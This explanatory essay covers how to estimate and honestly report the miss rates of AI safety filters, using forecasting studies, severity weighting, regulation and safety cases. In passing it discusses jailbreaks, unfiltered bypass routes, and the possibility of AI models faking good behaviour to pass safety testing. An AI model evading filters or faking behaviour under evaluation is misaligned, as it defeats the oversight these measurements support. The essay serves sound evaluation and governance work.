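Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that 1 prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The value of −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line it falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

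| Prompts | Harm probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

The developer in this example would learn that a million prompts will probably include one that produces harm about once in 20 tries, although no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

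Filter F's developer can't use the method yet. All ten answers to every prompt were harmless, so every estimated probability is zero, and zero has no logarithm. The developer would first need far more samples per prompt, or importance sampling.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing generated 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models.

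For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to drawing a bell curve through all the scores and reading off its upper end. That curve depends mostly on typical prompts, whereas the ten-point line depends only on the worst prompts.

| Result | Ten-point line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

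The line came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in forecasts of misuse from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, which seems high given how many forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

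Its forecasts, when wrong, are mostly too high, which is safer because a forecast that is too low could lead a company to release a model it should have held back. The log-normal curve's forecasts were too low about twice as often.

The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts would produce a given harmful output if each prompt were answered once. This is the closest equivalent of the 63% calculation, except that each prompt has its own probability. The average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal curve. The chance was sometimes high even when no single prompt was likely to produce that output.

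In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring how often a prompt gets any harmful answer takes many samples. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword specific to the substance. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. A keyword is a crude sign of a useful answer, but this test is closer to what a developer wants to know.

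### When test prompts and real prompts differ

The method assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments, because the researchers divided a single pool of prompts at random. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, and that they didn't study this. If users ask for different things, or look for wordings that work, the line no longer describes the prompts in use. A larger test drawn from the old population would make the forecast more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

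The forecast can also fail when the assumption holds. Suppose Filter F always misses one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 harmful requests. A test of 300 harmful prompts has only a 3% chance of including a request of that kind, and if it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from other kinds. But if the filter receives 10,000 harmful requests in a day, there is a 63% chance that at least one is of the kind it always misses.

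Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts for the worst prompt were too low for all eleven models they tested on real prompts, possibly for this kind of reason. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. In one example, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times lower than the highest probability among another 2,050, although they chose that example to illustrate a large error.

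This contrasts with the earlier results, where most forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that random noise in a ten-point fit tends to raise the forecast. The forecast is too low when the true curve bends upwards beyond the test data, or when the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. The prompts in the 2025 experiments all came from one model following one set of instructions, so they may have contained fewer rare kinds of prompt than real traffic. The WildChat results are probably the better guide to a public service, though they concern offensive words and models of at most 32 billion parameters.

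They fix this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial tasks, a password game and a simple maze-like world, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Training against a measurement can make it useless, so they let training change a prompt's score only when that lowered the prompt's risk. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was a factor of about 3.

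Angell and colleagues extended the approach to unseen prompts, using estimates of actual harm probabilities instead of the probability of one sentence. They put a random 30% of their 7,725 rewritten questions in a test set and treated the rest as prompts in use. If F is the share of test prompts with a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is:

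1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of test prompts exceed the threshold, a set of 300 new prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions matched the results well at different thresholds.

This was an easier task than the 2025 forecasts. The formula uses the test results directly, without extrapolating, so it gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the worst test prompt. The set of prompts in use was only about 2.3 times the size of the test set. With 25 rewrites of every question, a random split puts some version of practically every question in both sets. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of questions already in the test set, but gives little evidence about new questions.

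Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 prompt in 10 passes a low threshold, 1 in 10 of those passes a higher one, and 1 in 10 of those passes the highest, the final probability is 1 in 1,000. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals. They used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and changing that model changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

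For Filter F, a forecast from 300 prompts to one day's 10,000 requests would extrapolate by a factor of 33, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. A forecast for a full year would extrapolate by a factor of about 12,000, well beyond that range.

### Severity and the limits of an average

An overall miss rate counts an insult and a set of weapons instructions as one miss each. Suppose Filter F's 10,000 daily requests fall into three groups, and its developer scores the severity of each on a common scale. The scores here are invented:

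| Kind of request | Requests per day | Misses at 0.1% | Severity of each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 9,000 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Fraud | 990 | 0.99 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Weapons | 10 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Now suppose the filter is ten times worse at recognising weapons requests and misses 1% of them. The overall miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.101%, which no practical test would detect, but the expected harm rises almost tenfold. The developer therefore has to multiply miss rates by severity within each group before adding up the results.

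Even then, the total depends almost entirely on the score of 100,000. WHO can use DALYs because doctors have recorded how long diseases last and how many people die of them. Without such data, the developer would do better to publish the expected count for each group than a total that depends on one guess.

An average works well for harassment, because the service has about nine cases a day, the number varies little from month to month, and the company can respond to each one. It works badly for the weapons group, where an expected count of 0.01 a day means no misses on 99% of days, but over a year the expected count is 3.65 and the chance of at least one miss is 97%. If the harm is irreversible, the days without a miss don't make up for it.

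For weapons requests, the developer should start from the chance of any miss over a long period. To keep that chance below 1% a year with 3,650 requests, the miss rate has to be below about 1 in 365,000, or 5.6 log. Harassment requests are 900 times as common but need only 3 log to keep misses at nine a day. By the rule of three, showing 5.6 log would take about 1.1 million independent weapons prompts without a miss.

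The requirement for weapons would be lower if few people who received such an answer could use it. If only 1 in 1,000 could, 2.6 log would be enough to keep the yearly chance of actual harm below 1%. That is 3 log less than if everyone could use it, but nobody has measured the actual fraction.

WHO also advises water managers to exclude major storms and floods when they calculate a source's average contamination, because including them would force the plant to pay for extreme treatment all year. It recommends a separate plan for these emergencies, such as extra treatment or a different source of water. An AI company could similarly leave a sudden wave of successful attacks out of its everyday rate, but only if it could detect the attacks in time and stop them, for example by suspending the affected service.

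## Writing the claim and judging someone else's

Filter F's developer could truthfully advertise that the filter had no misses in 3,000 trials, or that it blocks at least 99.9% of harmful requests. A reader would probably conclude that at most 10 of the day's 10,000 harmful requests get through. Corrected for clustering and bypass, the number could be 105.

### Filter F, assembled

| Step | Share that gets through | LRV | Harmful requests getting through per day | Basis |
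|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Up to 0.1% | 3.0 | Up to 10 | No misses in 3,000 answers |
| Allowing for clustered answers | Up to 0.55% | 2.3 | Up to 55 | Assumed correlation of 0.5 |
| Adding the bypass | Up to 1.05% | 2.0 | Up to 105 | Estimated bypass of 0.5% |

The developer counted only the prompts, the answers and the misses, and found no misses. The correlation between answers to the same prompt is an assumption. The bypass is only partly measured, because route tests can find an unfiltered route and logs can show how much traffic it carries, but only an audit can estimate its share of the harmful requests. The figure of 10,000 harmful requests a day would also have to come from an audit.

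The headline claim doesn't hold under other reasonable assumptions either. If answers to the same prompt always agree, the total rises to 1.5%, or 150 a day. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, the total rises to about 1.2%. Even if the filter misses nothing, the bypass lets through 50 a day.

The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) includes a separate term for the chance that this assumption is wrong. In its example, testing a stop-sign recognition system on pictures from German streets puts an upper limit on the failure rate on German streets, and the chance that someone uses the system elsewhere is a separate probability. A cautious developer could count every request outside the tested range as a miss, which adds to the failure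 rate just as a bypass does. If 2% of harmful requests were unlike anything in Filter F's test, up to 3% could get through, an LRV of 1.5.

### A specimen claim

An honest claim for Filter F takes about 80 words. The version number, the date and the source of the prompts are made up:

> Filter F 2.1 (1 December 2026) lets through at most 1.05% of harmful requests, counted by answer, at 95% confidence. It missed nothing in ten answers to each of 300 English prompts written by our staff. We assumed a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt. We tested all 200 known routes and found one unfiltered, which carries about 0.5% of harmful requests. We tested the filter and the model's refusals together. We have not yet hired anyone to attack it.

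The claim gives the number of distinct prompts, so a reader who doubts the assumed correlation can redo the calculation. Someone who works in French can tell that the result may not apply. The claim's last sentence matters most to anyone worried about weapons, because people seeking help with weapons have the strongest reason to look for a way around the filter.

The claim doesn't cover false refusals, which need their own figure. A developer who had to publish the claim would probably close the unfiltered route first, and could then claim 0.55%.

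### Questioning a shorter claim

Most published claims are closer to "blocks 99.9% of harmful content". It is unclear from this wording what the 99.9% is a share of. If 200 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and a filter stops only half of those 200, about 99.9% of the outputs that reach users are harmless, although the filter's LRV is only 0.3.

A reader can improve the claim by asking questions. The answers in this example are invented, but none of them would be unusual:

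| Question | Company's answer | What the claim becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of what? | Answers to harmful test requests | The filter had a miss rate of 0.1% in a test |
| Out of how many? | 1,000, with one miss | The miss rate could be as high as 0.47% |
| How many different requests? | 100, with ten answers to each | In the worst case, it could be 4.7% |
| By which routes? | Typed text through the API | The result doesn't cover images or the company's own app |
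| Which version? | The one in service in March | The company has retrained the filter since |
| Who tried to beat it? | Nobody | The result doesn't cover deliberate attacks |

The full claim would be: "In March, our filter missed one of 1,000 answers when we sent each of 100 typed requests through the API ten times. Up to 4.7% of similar requests could get through. Nobody tried to evade the filter in this test, and we have since retrained it." Answering the second and third questions alone lowers the LRV from 3.0 to 1.3.

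Often the company won't answer. A reader can then use a rule of thumb from John D. Cook, who writes about applied mathematics. He halves the number of zeros in a very small claimed probability, so he treats one in a trillion as one in a million, and he considers even that optimistic. In his experience, such numbers often come from a lack of imagination or from wrongly assuming independence. In the British trial of Sally Clark, for example, the court squared the probability of one cot death to get the probability of two in the same family. Cook's rule would turn Filter F's headline 3.0 log into 1.5, which is harsher than the 2.0 calculated here but closer to it than 3.0 is.

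### What the law asks developers to report

US drinking water law sets the test, the formula and the required removal. AI law leaves much more to the company.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A company that signs the code must write a framework describing its risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier and its criteria for accepting a risk. It must justify the criteria and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. It must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, its safeguards become materially less effective. The commitment on frameworks doesn't set a maximum miss rate for filters.

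Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. A template that METR (2025) wrote for companies following the code has a heading for the effectiveness of safeguards. The 80 words about Filter F would fit under that heading.

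California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a report when it releases such a model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a miss rate, a margin of error or the number of prompts. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a filter's record on harassment is outside its scope.

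Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a filter miss alone doesn't count as one. For example, if a filter lets through a request for weapons instructions and no harm follows, the developer doesn't have to report it.

The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have more effect on how companies word their claims. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that quoted 99.9% for weapons requests while knowing about an unfiltered route might struggle to use that exemption, even though the figure correctly summarized its test.

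One document can serve both sets of rules, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does. Auditors could set a standard format for test results before legislators do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced support for four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors.

### Setting a target number

Even a well-worded claim leaves open what its number should permit. Some people want a numerical target, as in water treatment. The mathematician Terence Tao (2021), in *Nines of safety*, proposed measuring safety by the number of nines in the probability of avoiding a bad outcome:

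nines of safety = −log₁₀(probability of the bad outcome)

Tao's scale of nines is the log removal value applied to risk in general. Tao mainly argues that percentages hide the differences that matter. Success rates of 98% and 99% look alike, but the first means twice as many failures, a difference of 0.3 nines. Rates of 50% and 51% differ by only 0.01 nines. The scale also makes different risks comparable. People accept a weather forecast that is wrong a quarter of the time (0.6 nines), but would refuse to board an aircraft with a one in 1,000 chance of crashing (3 nines).

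Repeated exposure lowers the number of nines. Going from a daily risk to a yearly one subtracts 2.6, and going from one request to 10,000 subtracts 4. Filter F has 2.0 nines per harmful request, so it has minus 2 over a day of 10,000 such requests. Tao reads a negative result as a sign that failure is very likely. Filter F would need five nines per request to have one nine of safety against any miss in a day. Tao warns that these conversions assume independence and are only a crude first approximation.

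Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a summary sheet for a safety engineering course, teaches this scale to AI safety students as "nines of reliability". It notes that each extra nine means ten times as many operations between failures but takes more work to gain than the last.

A company or regulator can set a target before seeing any results, so nobody can decide afterwards that whatever the filter achieved was good enough. Such targets also have plenty of precedent. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects thresholds from other fields and argues that most are set so that failures practically never happen, even where much less is at stake than human extinction.

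But such targets soon become too strict to verify by testing. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives the general form of the rule of three. A test with no failures needs at least −ln(α) ÷ p trials to support a failure probability of p, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. The numerator is 3.0 for 95% confidence and 9.2 for 99.99%. For the earlier weapons target of one miss in 365,000, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% would increase the number of independent prompts needed from 1.1 million to 3.4 million.

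A company that can't run that many tests may be tempted to reach the target by multiplying the miss rates of filters it assumes are independent. Choosing the target is also harder than it is for cars. The driving paper starts from the accident rate of human drivers and requires the automated system to be 20 to 1,000 times safer, but safety filters have no comparable baseline. Targets therefore seem most useful for common, limited harms such as harassment, where a developer can test to 3 log and count the misses in service.

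### Making the rate part of a safety case

For rarer and more serious harms, many researchers would make the rate one piece of evidence in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a UK Ministry of Defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, compares this to how engineers justify a skyscraper by analysing its structure, since they can't test whether it will fall down. The paper concedes that this approach lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing.

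*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example for AI safeguards. It replaces the miss rate with the time an attacker needs. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour of work. Account bans count as extra time, which a separate team estimates by trying to open new accounts.

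A model then converts the delay into risk. If an unprotected assistant answers Q requests a day, someone who needs r answers takes r ÷ Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the time spent evading them, and fewer people are willing to spend the longer total. The expected harm per year is:

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is an average across people who would keep trying for different lengths of time. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the harm expected without the assistant from the harm expected with it.

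For example, suppose that ten novices a year attempt a project that requires 80 answers at two a day, and that everyone who persists long enough succeeds:

| Situation | Days needed | Share who would persist | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 40 | 20% | 2.0 |
| One day of evasion for every answer | 120 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Ten days to find one jailbreak that always works | 50 | 15% | 1.5 |

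The safeguards in the third row cut the added successes from 1.9 a year to 0.1, while those in the fourth row cut them only to 1.4.

Filter F's 1.05% could fit either row. If every try has an independent 1.05% chance of success, an attacker needs about 95 tries per answer, or 7,600 in all, and would probably lose several accounts. But an attacker who learns of the unfiltered route needs only one try per answer.

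Clymer and colleagues also plan for the safeguards to weaken. The red team keeps working after release, and once warned that risk will cross the threshold, the developer has a month to fix the problem or restrict access, a deadline they describe as arbitrary. In their simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, because each attempt takes a novice a long time. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic because people readily share what works.

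This approach connects the measurement to a decision and lists the assumptions that connection depends on, so an outsider can dispute one without rejecting everything else. It can also include bans and fast patching, which a miss rate leaves out.

But a well-structured argument can still rest on weak evidence. In this example, expert judgement supports several crucial claims, including that the requests are representative and that the model's parameters are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say it suits harms that take weeks of work better than harms that need only a few answers. One branch of the argument relies on the judgement that AI models in 2025 couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to establish this again for every new AI model.

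A safety case can also rely on a number without accounting for its uncertainty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to assumptions about independence and unchanging conditions. Yet the paper's example accepts a system because the estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25, with no margin of error. If that score were a failure rate from 50 independent trials, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.29, which is above the threshold, so the system would not pass.

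The company usually writes its own safety case, which gives it a reason to overlook problems like this. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore proposes that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", so that a regulator hears both sides as a court would.

OpenAI has begun to move in this direction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before each new stage of use, and that the company held back GPT-6.1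 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. Much of this concerns containing models during research, but outside parties also test the protections against misuse.

### Risks that no measured rate may license

Some researchers argue that no rate measured on past inputs can justify taking a catastrophic risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives three reasons: nobody has base rates for such failures, AI systems keep changing, and there is no workable list of the ways they could fail. The paper treats any catastrophic failure rate above zero as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Nines of safety* discussion similarly argued that probabilities don't make sense for human extinction, because they suit repeated events where people care about the proportion of outcomes.

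Cotra (2026) makes a similar case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, but about humans losing control of AI rather than filter misses. She argues that this risk is hard to limit confidently to any figure even for the next few months, because AI could suddenly become much more capable. She thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so publishing more of the underlying evidence is more urgent than auditing the claims.

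Even researchers who doubt that testing is enough can overstate what a clean record shows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that testing and red-teaming provide no rigorous guarantee, because testers may miss a serious flaw. But it also suggests that a car that has driven a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. A car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without failing.

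The best reply is that other industries accept catastrophic risks without measuring them directly. No test could confirm aviation's one-in-a-billion target or California's 20 log for viruses. *Epistemic Norms* concedes this for aviation, describing the figure as a target for the argument and not a measurement. However, aviation and water treatment have long experience of how their parts fail, which AI lacks. That supports the objection for now, but better evidence could narrow the gap.

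The objection also applies only to granting permission, because a measured rate can be enough to refuse it. In the earlier example, keeping the yearly chance of any weapons miss below 1% required 5.6 log, or 2.6 log if only one recipient in 1,000 could use the answer. Filter F can support only 2.0 log, so its developer can tell that it isn't good enough for that job without settling the dispute.
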